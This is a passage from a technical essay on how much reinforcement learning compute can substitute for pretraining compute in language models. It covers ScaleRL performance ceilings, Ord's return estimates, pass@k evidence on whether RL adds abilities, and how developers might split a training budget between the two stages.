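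The equivalent compute is also harder to estimate at high scores, where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A rise from 50 to 51 percent then corresponds to 1.1 times the compute, and a rise from 95 to 96 percent to 1.7 times, so a few lucky answers at high scores can change the estimate considerably. For very large multiples, the equivalent pretraining run might be impossible because there may not be enough text.

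### When the multiple grows with the base model

Write x for ln P, S₀(x) for the score with little RL and S₁(x) for the score with much more. The multiple m is the factor that makes the two scores equal:

S₀(x + ln m) = S₁(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x and rearranging gives

d(ln m)/dx = S₁′(x) / S₀′(x + ln m) − 1

The two slopes on the right are taken at the same score, not at the same pretraining compute. If they are equal, the multiple is constant, and RL shifts the whole curve sideways. If the curve with more RL is steeper, the multiple grows as the base model improves, and if it is shallower, the multiple shrinks. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) illustrates the first two cases for software improvements in general.

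In pretraining, some improvements are worth more at larger scale, while others give about the same gain at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares LSTMs, an older type of network, with the transformers that replaced them. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, it finds that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at reaching 2.5, so its advantage grows with scale. The later improvements to the transformer that the paper tests gave a nearly constant multiple. All the networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying these results to large models requires a long extrapolation.

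Their work also gives a reason not to multiply the tenfold gain from reasoning by other published gains. When they measured several improvements individually, the gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. The size of a gain also depends on the reference model, so estimates of the gain from RL may not be comparable if they start from different base models, even if the RL is the same.

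The multiple for RL may also grow because developers use more RL on their larger models. On the additive reading, the multiple depends on how much RL compute increases but not on the base model. In the chess experiment, ten times the RL compute offset roughly a twofold cut in pretraining compute. At that rate, a developer who increases both pretraining and RL compute tenfold would double the multiple even if the two didn't interact. A rising multiple across successive releases would therefore show a positive interaction only if their RL compute were known.

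Public data can't yet show whether reinforcement learning is worth more on larger frontier models. The OpenAI estimates all use GPT-4o as the base and the Anthropic ones all use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they can't show how the multiple changes with scale. In February 2026, Ho wrote that public data on post-training compute was still too limited to estimate a trend. His best guess was that software progress of every kind, including post-training, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That figure doesn't isolate the gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists its work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no newer estimate of that gain.

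For controlled experiments on chess models, the fits of Shen and colleagues imply that a hundredfold increase in RL compute is worth about 3.3 times the pretraining on a model with a loss of 0.60, and about 3.6 times on one with a loss of 0.55. The difference is well within the fitting error, so these results are consistent with a constant multiple.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, studied a related method on language models, with SFT instead of RL. They had a large teacher model answer the same general-purpose questions with and without written reasoning, then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on one set of answers or the other. The figures below use the models' average scores to estimate how much larger a model trained on plain answers would have to be to match one trained on reasoning. They are interpolated between model sizes on a logarithmic scale.

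| Model size | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Maths, open-ended | Maths, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.7 | below 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5B | 6.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 3B | 4.2 | 1.5 | above 4.7 | 3.5 |

The multiple grows with size in three of the four columns. If Alibaba pretrained every size on the same number of tokens, these are also multiples of pretraining compute. On open-ended general questions, the gain fell from 16.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 12.5 at 3 billion, but the multiple rose slightly. At 7 billion parameters and above, the data give only a lower bound on the multiple, because the model trained on reasoning scored higher than the largest model trained on plain answers.

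These results are the best available hint that the multiple grows for language models, but they may not carry over to RL. Every model learned from the same teacher's reasoning, whereas in RL a weak model has to find correct solutions itself, which could make the multiple grow even faster. The models trained on reasoning also wrote answers about 7 to 15 times as long, so the multiples again include the benefit of extra thinking.

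The multiples also exclude the compute used for training. Boizard and colleagues found that, for the same fine-tuning compute, a larger model trained on plain answers usually did better than a smaller one trained on reasoning. On open-ended maths, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers roughly matched the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning, and its fine-tuning took 1.6 times less compute. That figure excludes pretraining, which would have taken 4.7 times as much compute for the larger model on the same number of tokens.

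## How far more reinforcement learning can take a fixed base model

A developer that can't afford a larger base model can still run RL for longer on the one it has, but the extra RL makes up for missing pretraining only while it keeps improving the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how the gains level off. In most of their experiments, they trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They combined the best-performing settings into a recipe called ScaleRL.

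### The ScaleRL curve

They describe each run with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and C is RL compute, here in GPU-hours. The other four quantities are constant within a run:

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as C grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, A − R₀. A smaller value means faster progress.
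- B sets the steepness. With a larger B, the model makes more of its gain close to C_mid.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. The fit gives A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. Solving the formula for C gives the compute needed for any share s of the possible gain, C = C_mid × (s/(1 − s))^(1/B):

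| Share of the possible gain | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,900 |
| 80% | 24,700 |
| 90% | 39,700 |
| 99% | 163,000 |
| 99.9% | 634,000 |
| 100% | no finite amount |

On this curve, the second 50,000 GPU-hours took the model from 93 to 98 percent of the possible gain, adding at most 3 percentage points to its score. Unlimited further training would add less than 1.5 points.

The ceiling is an extrapolation, so it depends on the formula used. A power law fitted to the same first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 100 percent, but the run levelled off near 65 percent. The S-curve may not predict every run so well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of such forecasts varied with the training mixture and the subject tested.

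### Where the isoquant ends

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with about 17 billion active parameters, for 50,000 GPU-hours. Scout's fitted ceiling is 0.710, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the RL compute.

Both models can reach a pass rate of 60 percent, so at that level extra RL can make up for a weaker base. Only Scout can reach 70 percent. If a series of base models filled the gap between the two, the isoquant for 70 percent would include only those with ceilings above 70 percent. It would become vertical as pretraining fell toward the amount that gives a ceiling of exactly 70 percent.

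The S-curve also gives the elasticity of substitution near that limit. Let P₀ be the pretraining compute at which the ceiling equals the target R.

1. When C is far above C_mid, the pass rate falls short of the ceiling by about D/C^B, where D is a constant.
2. To reach the target, this shortfall must equal A − R. Near P₀, A − R is proportional to P − P₀, so the RL compute required is proportional to (P − P₀)^(−1/B).
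3. The slope of the isoquant is then proportional to (P − P₀)^(−1/B − 1).
4. Dividing the exponent in step 2 by the one in step 3 gives σ = 1/(1 + B).

With B = 1.70, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.37, so pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute are strong complements near a ceiling. In the chess experiment, the elasticity was about 0.95 on the straight part of the curves.

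The calculation assumes that the ceiling rises smoothly with pretraining, but Khatri and colleagues compared only two models, which also differ in architecture and data. Other evidence also suggests that the ceiling rises. In chess, Shen and colleagues fitted higher ceilings for models with lower pretraining loss. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to base models without human-written solutions, and reported a higher ceiling and faster learning per sample with a trillion parameters than with 104 billion.

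### The ceiling also depends on the recipe

Changes to the training method move the ceiling too. The table gives the fitted values for four ScaleRL runs:

| Run | Ceiling | C_mid, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8B model, 2,048 attempts per batch instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

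Longer attempts and larger batches each slow early progress but raise the ceiling by 3.5 points, somewhat more than the 2-point margin of error. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which is more than the difference between the two base models. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

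The ceiling also depends on the choice of problems. ScaleRL trains repeatedly on about 52,000 problems, and it reached a higher ceiling when it dropped those that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time. New, harder problems might raise it further. A run that levels off therefore shows the base model's limit only under one recipe and one set of problems. Changing both may cost the developer less than repeating pretraining.

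### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways to get more from a fixed base model: RL and letting the model reason for longer when it answers a question. Longer reasoning uses inference compute, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model. Ord read the following figures off charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3. The scores are for AIME, and the third row uses a different version of the test.

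| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The RL lines are about half as steep as the inference lines, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The exact slopes in the table give about 4,300-fold or 7,400-fold, so he has rounded up.

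He checks the rule against charts that show how scores rise with the number of tokens a model uses. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 matches o3's scores with about a third of the tokens. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not published how much RL it used for GPT-5.

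Ord also separates two ways RL raises scores, by improving answers of a given length and by making longer reasoning productive. Using Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude models, he compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with its probable predecessor. At equal answer length, the reasoning model scored only a little higher. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which the earlier model could not do productively.

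Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, and may save users from needing three times as many tokens. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point and that other leading developers were close to it.

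His conversion to pretraining combines this rule with older estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. The rule doubles the number of tenfold steps, so achieving the same gain through RL takes a millionfold increase in RL compute. On these estimates, a tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. The chess experiment gave a figure of about 2, but the two settings have so little in common that the agreement may be chance.

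### Objections to the estimate

One objection is that comparing slopes leaves out the point at which more inference stops helping. Taken literally, Ord's rule implies that a model with 10,000 times less RL could catch up by using 100 times the inference compute. A base model with almost no RL would probably stop improving long before that. On this view, the main benefit of RL is that it lets a model use more inference before it stops improving. Ord agrees that RL makes long reasoning useful, but points out that users then have to pay for that reasoning on every question.

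Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, provides a partial test. He compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, which had already learned to reason at length. He picked problems on which the RL model finished more often and scored higher under a tight token limit, then gave the starting model 64,000 tokens:

| Limit used to pick the problems | Starting model at that limit | Starting model at 64,000 tokens | RL model |
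|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 44% | 80% | 68% |
| 8,000 tokens | 38% | 59% | 65% |

Extra inference replaced all of the RL gain in the first case and most of it in the second. But these starting models could already use long reasoning, so the results don't show that extra inference could do the same for a plain base model.

Another objection is that Ord's measure of compute doesn't show how many training steps were taken. Attempts tend to get longer during RL. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute grows with n², so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of n then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute, which would be enough to explain the difference between OpenAI's two slopes. In DeepSeek's R1 training, attempts grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. At that rate, going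 from 800 to 8,000 steps takes about 51 times as many tokens, rather than 100, so the effect is large but a little smaller than if length were proportional to n.

Developers could limit the length of the model's reasoning to get more training steps from the same compute, but longer reasoning also helps improve the score. In ScaleRL, the shorter limit gave faster progress but a lower ceiling. Returns also diminished in runs that cut off reasoning at 12,000 tokens or less, so growing length can't be the only cause of diminishing returns.

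Comparisons between released models have a different weakness, because OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of RL. If GPT-5 has a better base than o3, Ord's method attributes some of the gain from pretraining to RL. If GPT-5 had much less than ten times the RL, the method underestimates the gain from each unit of RL. The training curves for o1 and o3 are better evidence than the token comparisons, but joining them into one line still assumes nothing else important changed.

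There is some reason to doubt this. In the long ScaleRL run, performance rises from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain with only about five times the compute, while OpenAI's combined line keeps rising over a 10,000-fold range. The tests and recipes differ, but one way to get such a long rise is to keep adding harder problems, allowing longer attempts or improving the base model. If OpenAI did that, its line shows the returns to its whole development programme and is weaker evidence of how far RL can take one fixed model.

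### Whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

The average pass rate could level off because the model has become reliable at everything it could already do, or because it has learned new methods and then run out of problems it can learn from. In the first case, RL can replace pretraining only on problems that the base model occasionally solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL extends what a base model can solve. They used pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They compared base models with released RL versions in maths, and made similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter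 base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On one AIME test, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain much of its success. In their RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell steadily.

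If this holds generally, a base model's pass@k at large k limits the pass@1 that RL can reach. That limit still leaves RL much room to improve pass@1, since the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the pass@1 of every RL algorithm tested. But more RL lowered pass@256, so it couldn't make up for missing pretraining if the target were pass@256. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k across the range of k, which suggests that the limit applies to learning from a model's own attempts.

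Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would change their result. ProRL (2025) reported that it does. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. If that finding is right, RL can replace some pretraining even on problems the base model appears unable to solve. ScaleRL ran for about 3.5 times as many steps, but its fitted curves track average pass rates, so they don't show which problems became solvable.

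Yang is more sceptical. He splits each gain in pass@1 into finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never exceeded 2.1 points on his four sets of physics and maths problems, after subtracting the equivalent loss on problems that only the starting model solved. For ProRL v2, a later model from the project, the whole gain on physics came from finishing more often when the token limit was the one used in training. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model solved, about five held up when he sampled again or read the solutions.

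His study is limited because it is a preprint by a single researcher, its main physics set excludes problems that a similar model never solved, and almost all of the RL recipes trained mainly on maths. But eight failed attempts is a low bar for calling a problem beyond the starting model, which makes the small result more convincing for these subjects.

### What happens to individual moves in chess

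Pass@k can't show what RL did to the choices inside an answer. In chess, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL, averaged over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. They sorted the changes mainly into these groups:

| Change | Definition | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a known move | The correct move was already among the top three and gained probability | Easy puzzles |
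| Finding a rare move | The correct move had a probability below 5 percent and entered the top three | Harder puzzles |
| Reinforcing an error | The correct move stayed outside the top three, and the wrong move the model preferred gained probability | Harder puzzles |

RL therefore did more than exaggerate the existing differences between the model's probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested whether exaggeration alone could explain the change by raising every probability to a common power and rescaling, and this fitted only moderately well.

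On easy puzzles, longer pretraining and more RL both make a familiar correct move more likely, so each can partly substitute for the other. On hard puzzles, RL can substitute for pretraining when it makes a rare correct move more likely. But RL can also reinforce an error, and more of the same training then makes the problem worse. A base model that already ranked the correct move highly would have been less likely to have this problem. These gains and losses partly cancel, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed for the larger models.

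However, a model that learns to play a previously rare move more often has not necessarily gained a new ability. A model that plays the correct move 4 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts. RL also did more to improve the moves that the models considered than to deepen their search, and the models still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

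### How the same process can widen or narrow coverage

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 maths problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In most cases pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in maths. The main exception was BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on that task and pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent, even though the training data contained no BoxNet problems.

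In one theory, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on similar training problems more likely and suppresses the rest, while keeping the relative probabilities that the base model gave the remaining strategies. Suppose a problem can be solved only with a strategy that the base model picks twice in 10,000 attempts on average, and that the model always carries it out correctly. The base model then has about a 19 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL eliminates strategies that made up 70 percent of the base model's choices but keeps this one, the strategy's probability rises to about 6.7 in 10,000, and the chance of solving the problem rises to about 50 percent. If RL eliminates this strategy too, the chance falls to zero.

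Coverage can therefore grow without any new strategies. The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't rule out that RL also creates new ones. In a comparison on 240 questions, 12.7 percent of the RL model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model. But 16 attempts would often miss an approach that the base model uses 5 percent of the time, so these may be existing strategies that RL made more common.

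Whether RL can substitute for pretraining depends more on how much compute it takes to make a strategy usable than on whether the strategy is strictly new. A base model gives a tiny probability to almost any answer, but a developer can't sample a million attempts for every question. If RL makes a model succeed regularly where it used to succeed once in 5,000 attempts, it has done what more pretraining might have done. But the developer loses something pretraining had supplied if RL eliminates the only strategy that works.

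Other work from 2026 suggests that the balance depends on the length of training and the choice of problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model got right only after a short RL run. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but the paper also finds that sustained RL can add modest improvements in reasoning. Tang and colleagues report that RL first widened the range of problems their trillion-parameter model could solve, then, over a longer phase, made it more reliable within that range.

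*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, losses on other problems offset more of these gains. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. Developers may therefore be able to preserve more of the range of problems a base model can solve by dropping problems from training once the model has mastered them, as ScaleRL does to raise its performance ceiling.

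## How to divide a training budget between the two stages

A developer with a fixed budget gets the best model by shifting compute between pretraining and RL until an extra FLOP would raise the model's score by the same amount in either stage. The best split depends on how the effects of the two stages combine.

### The best share under each form

As before, r_P is the number of points that a rise of one in the logarithm of pretraining compute, P, adds to the score, and r_C is the same for RL compute, C. The best RL share follows in three steps:

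1. One more FLOP adds r_P/P points in pretraining and r_C/C points in RL.
2. At the best split the two are equal, so C/P = r_C/r_P.
3. RL's share of the total, C/(P + C), is then r_C/(r_P + r_C).

If the two stages contribute additively, the score is a ln P + b ln C, where P is pretraining compute and C is RL compute. The returns a and b are constant, so the best RL share is b/(a + b) at every budget. With returns of 5 points for pretraining and 3 for RL, that share is 37.5 percent. Ord's rule of thumb, in which a is three times b, gives 25 percent. In the chess experiment, ten times the RL compute replaced about half the pretraining compute, which gives 23 percent.

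When the two stages interact, the best way to divide the budget depends on its size. The table starts from the same returns of 5 and 3 points, with the budget already well divided, and then increases the budget.

| Interaction, d | Starting budget | 10 times the budget | 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 41% | 45% |
| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| −1 | 37.5% | 6% | formula breaks down |

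With a positive interaction, each stage's return grows with the logarithm of the other stage's compute. These growing terms eventually far exceed the constants a and b, so the two returns become nearly equal and RL's share approaches one half. Even a millionfold increase in the budget only brings the share to 47 percent. With a negative interaction, a better base model leaves RL less to add, so RL's share shrinks as the budget grows. Beyond about 13 times the starting budget, the formula allows negative returns to RL and is no longer usable.

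The functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, behave differently. If P and C both double, the rate at which one replaces the other stays the same, so the best share is the same at every budget. That holds for complements and substitutes alike, which means that complementarity alone gives a developer no reason to raise RL's share as its budget grows. The elasticity matters when the two stages cost different amounts per FLOP. If an RL FLOP costs q times as much as a pretraining FLOP, and λ is the weight on pretraining, the ratio of spending on RL to spending on pretraining is

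q^(1 − σ) × ((1 − λ)/λ)^σ

The next table uses λ = 0.75. Its last column uses a cost ratio of 20, roughly the factor by which GPU-hours per FLOP differed between Olmo 3's pretraining and its later training.

| Case | σ | RL share at equal cost | RL share of spending at 20 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.5 | 37% | 72% |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 25% | 25% |
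| Closer substitutes | 2 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | ∞ | 0% | 0% |

If the two stages must be used in fixed proportions, the required ratio determines how the budget is split. The version in the table needs equal amounts of both inputs, while one that needed four pretraining FLOPs for every RL FLOP would give RL 20 percent of the compute. If the stages are perfect substitutes, the developer puts the whole budget into the one that adds more per dollar, which here is pretraining.

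In the Cobb–Douglas case, the best split of GPU-hours between the two stages doesn't depend on how many GPU-hours a FLOP takes in each. The chess results came close to this case, with an elasticity of about 0.95. If language models behave similarly, a developer whose RL FLOPs each take 20 times as many GPU-hours as its pretraining FLOPs should still spend about a quarter of its GPU-hours on RL, but that quarter would supply less than 2 percent of its total FLOPs.

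### The split in the chess experiment

Shen and colleagues looked for the best split in two ways, starting with the runs they had made. For a given model size and total budget, stopping pretraining earlier leaves more compute for RL but gives it a weaker base model. They took every available checkpoint, spent the rest of the budget on RL, and kept the best pass@1. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best split's RL share rises from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grows. At small budgets, the extra RL from stopping pretraining early did not make up for the weaker base model.

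The steep rise is probably partly due to the fixed model size. Extra pretraining could only add tokens, and adding tokens can't remove the loss that comes from a small model. A developer who could choose a larger model would not run out of gains from pretraining so quickly.

To let the model size vary too, they used their fitted law to predict the results of runs they had not made. The search works as follows:

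1. Choose one of 13 model sizes, from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, and one of 260 total budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs.
2. Try about 400 splits. Each sets a number of pretraining tokens, and RL gets what remains after pretraining and SFT.
3. Predict the pretraining loss from the model size and tokens, then predict pass@1 from the loss and the RL compute. The prediction may not fall below the score that SFT alone would give.
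4. Keep the best split for each size, then the best size for each budget.

As the budget grows, the best model size increases. RL's share of the budget is about 20 percent at the point where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice and about 28 percent where the 680-million-parameter model does. The best number of pretraining tokens stays close to the optimum that the loss formula gives for pretraining alone. On this evidence, a developer can reserve compute for RL and plan a smaller pretraining run with the rest in the usual way.

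The share formula gives similar numbers. With the fits for 10^19 FLOPs of RL, the best RL share is about 21 percent for base models with losses of 0.60 and 0.55, and about 24 percent for one with a loss of 0.50. Better pretraining raises this share by steepening the gains from RL, but over this range it also increases the returns to further pretraining, which nearly cancels the rise. Below a loss of about 0.49, the returns to pretraining start to shrink because the loss is approaching its floor of 0.412, and RL's share can then rise faster.

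The law has no ceiling, so it may allocate too much RL to small models at large budgets. Its predictions above 680 million parameters are extrapolations.

These shares are also in FLOPs. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours. Even if every attempt had run to the length limit, the steps would have used about 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, or roughly 1 percent of what the chips could do at full speed in that time. The same shares of a budget measured in GPU-hours would therefore allow far less RL relative to pretraining.

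### Why the exact share matters little

Near the best split, moving a little of the budget from one stage to the other barely changes capability, because the gain from one stage nearly offsets the loss from the other. The table assumes a Cobb–Douglas function whose best RL share is 25 percent. Its second row shows the share of the budget each split wastes, meaning how much smaller the budget could be at the best split and still reach the same capability.

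| RL share | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget wasted | 45% | 20% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 42% |

Any RL share between 15 and 35 percent is nearly as good as the optimum. Shen and colleagues' predictions were similarly flat, with a band of RL shares around the optimum scoring within 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points of the best. The whole band moved upwards as the budget grew, which is better evidence that the best RL share rises with budget than it is for any single percentage. But their law was typically off by 1.9 points on runs that weren't used to fit it, several times even the larger margin, so the true band could be wider.

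*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument about dividing annotated examples between SFT and later RL-based training. It looks for the range of ratios that come close to the best result rather than the single best ratio, because results depend so much on the task, the model family and the training method.

### A different score gives a different split

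The RL shares for chess apply to pass@1. RL did little to improve the larger models' pass@16. When r_C is close to zero, the best RL share is also close to zero, and most of the budget should go to pretraining.

Pretraining loss also explained 89 percent of the variation in pass@16 after SFT, compared with 77 percent for pass@1. With more pretraining, a model can find more correct moves within sixteen attempts, even without RL.

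If users take the model's first answer, the developer should therefore choose a larger RL share than if the system generates many attempts and checks them. Similarly, a split that maximizes a maths score may leave too little pretraining for users who mostly ask about facts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes reasoning scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 to a larger compute budget, but acknowledges that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had fewer total training FLOPs.

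### Supervised fine-tuning as a third option

Shen and colleagues gave every model the same SFT examples, so extra compute could go only to pretraining or RL. In Patel and colleagues' simplified model, the developer also chooses how much SFT to do.

In that model, pretraining trains the autoencoder for 1,000 updates, each of which uses the whole dataset. Pretraining on a dataset with four examples per input dimension takes 20,000 units of compute. SFT and RL take the same amount of compute per episode. With 1,000 input dimensions and six decisions per episode, 20,000 units would be enough for about 3.3 million episodes of either. Patel and colleagues searched numerically for the amounts of pretraining, SFT and RL that give the highest final accuracy for each total budget.

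Pretraining takes the largest share, as it does in chess, but the RL share first rises with the budget and then falls. When every SFT label is correct, SFT is the best use of the fine-tuning budget. As more labels are wrong, the model learns less from SFT and RL's share grows.

Patel and colleagues also compared shorter pipelines, with 30 percent of the labels wrong. With small budgets, pretraining followed by SFT beat pretraining followed by RL, because RL took too long to get its first rewards. With larger budgets, RL overtook SFT because the checker makes no mistakes. When compute was scarce, using all three stages worked best at every budget they tested.

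The disagreement about large budgets has several likely causes:

- **SFT competes with RL.** When Patel and colleagues held pretraining fixed and raised the fine-tuning budget, the best split moved towards SFT, because a longer SFT phase lowers the error that RL finally reaches. The chess experiment fixed the amount of SFT, so it could not show such a shift.
- **The labels differ.** The search that produced the rise and fall assumed that 20 percent of SFT labels were wrong. With cleaner or noisier labels, RL would get a different share, and its peak could come at a different budget.
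- **Pretraining does different work.** A chess model learns to play during pretraining, so it can already solve some puzzles. The autoencoder gives the student better inputs but no skill at the task.
- **Pretraining has different costs.** The chess models saw their pretraining games once, while the autoencoder goes through its data 1,000 times. Part of pretraining's large share in the simplified model reflects that assumption.

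RL's share rises at first in both studies, so the chess runs may have used budgets too small to show a later fall. No one has tested this. A chess experiment that also varied SFT would be the obvious test.

Studies commonly find that pretraining should get the most compute. The trend in RL's share is much less certain because it depends on whether good worked solutions are available. A developer with plenty of correct solutions has reason to use more SFT, while one working on problems with no written solutions has to rely on RL earlier.

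### What developers have spent

Few developers publish enough to calculate RL's share of a training budget, and outside estimates can be far off. DeepSeek built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI reports Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs and cost about $1 million, about 20 percent of the cost of pretraining V3.

DeepSeek's own figures are much lower. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the whole project at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, a version trained by RL directly from the base model, took 101,000 of those hours, creating SFT data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip. The R1 project therefore took about 5.5 percent as many hours as pretraining, and R1's own run took about 1.5 percent. The ratio would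 probably be even lower in FLOPs, because generating attempts leaves much of a chip idle.

The table compares these with other figures, all stated relative to pretraining. A ratio of x corresponds to an RL share of x/(1 + x).

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Unit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | FLOPs | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.5% | FLOPs | Calculated from published token counts |
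| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | FLOPs | Estimate by Epoch AI from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, whole project | 5.5% | GPU-hours | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | FLOPs | Estimate reported by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Compute | Ord's judgement |

RL's share of training compute in these models ranges from almost nothing to half. The chess optimum is an RL share of 20 to 28 percent, or 25 to 39 percent of pretraining compute, so most of these models had much less RL than the chess frontier would suggest, and Grok 4 had more. If the best share were 25 percent, the table of wasted budgets implies that a 5 percent share would waste about a fifth of the budget and an equal split about an eighth.

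These figures are weak evidence that the developers chose badly. Most of them describe models from early in the development of reasoning training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL but working to raise this to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. The two lowest figures are also misleading on their own. Before RL, Microsoft and Nvidia trained these models by SFT on reasoning from other companies' models. Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini and Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, so OpenAI and DeepSeek had already paid for the RL behind that reasoning.

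A developer may choose its split because good reinforcement learning problems are scarce, it has a release date to meet, or it already has a base model, so the choice doesn't show which split is best.

### What the formulas leave out

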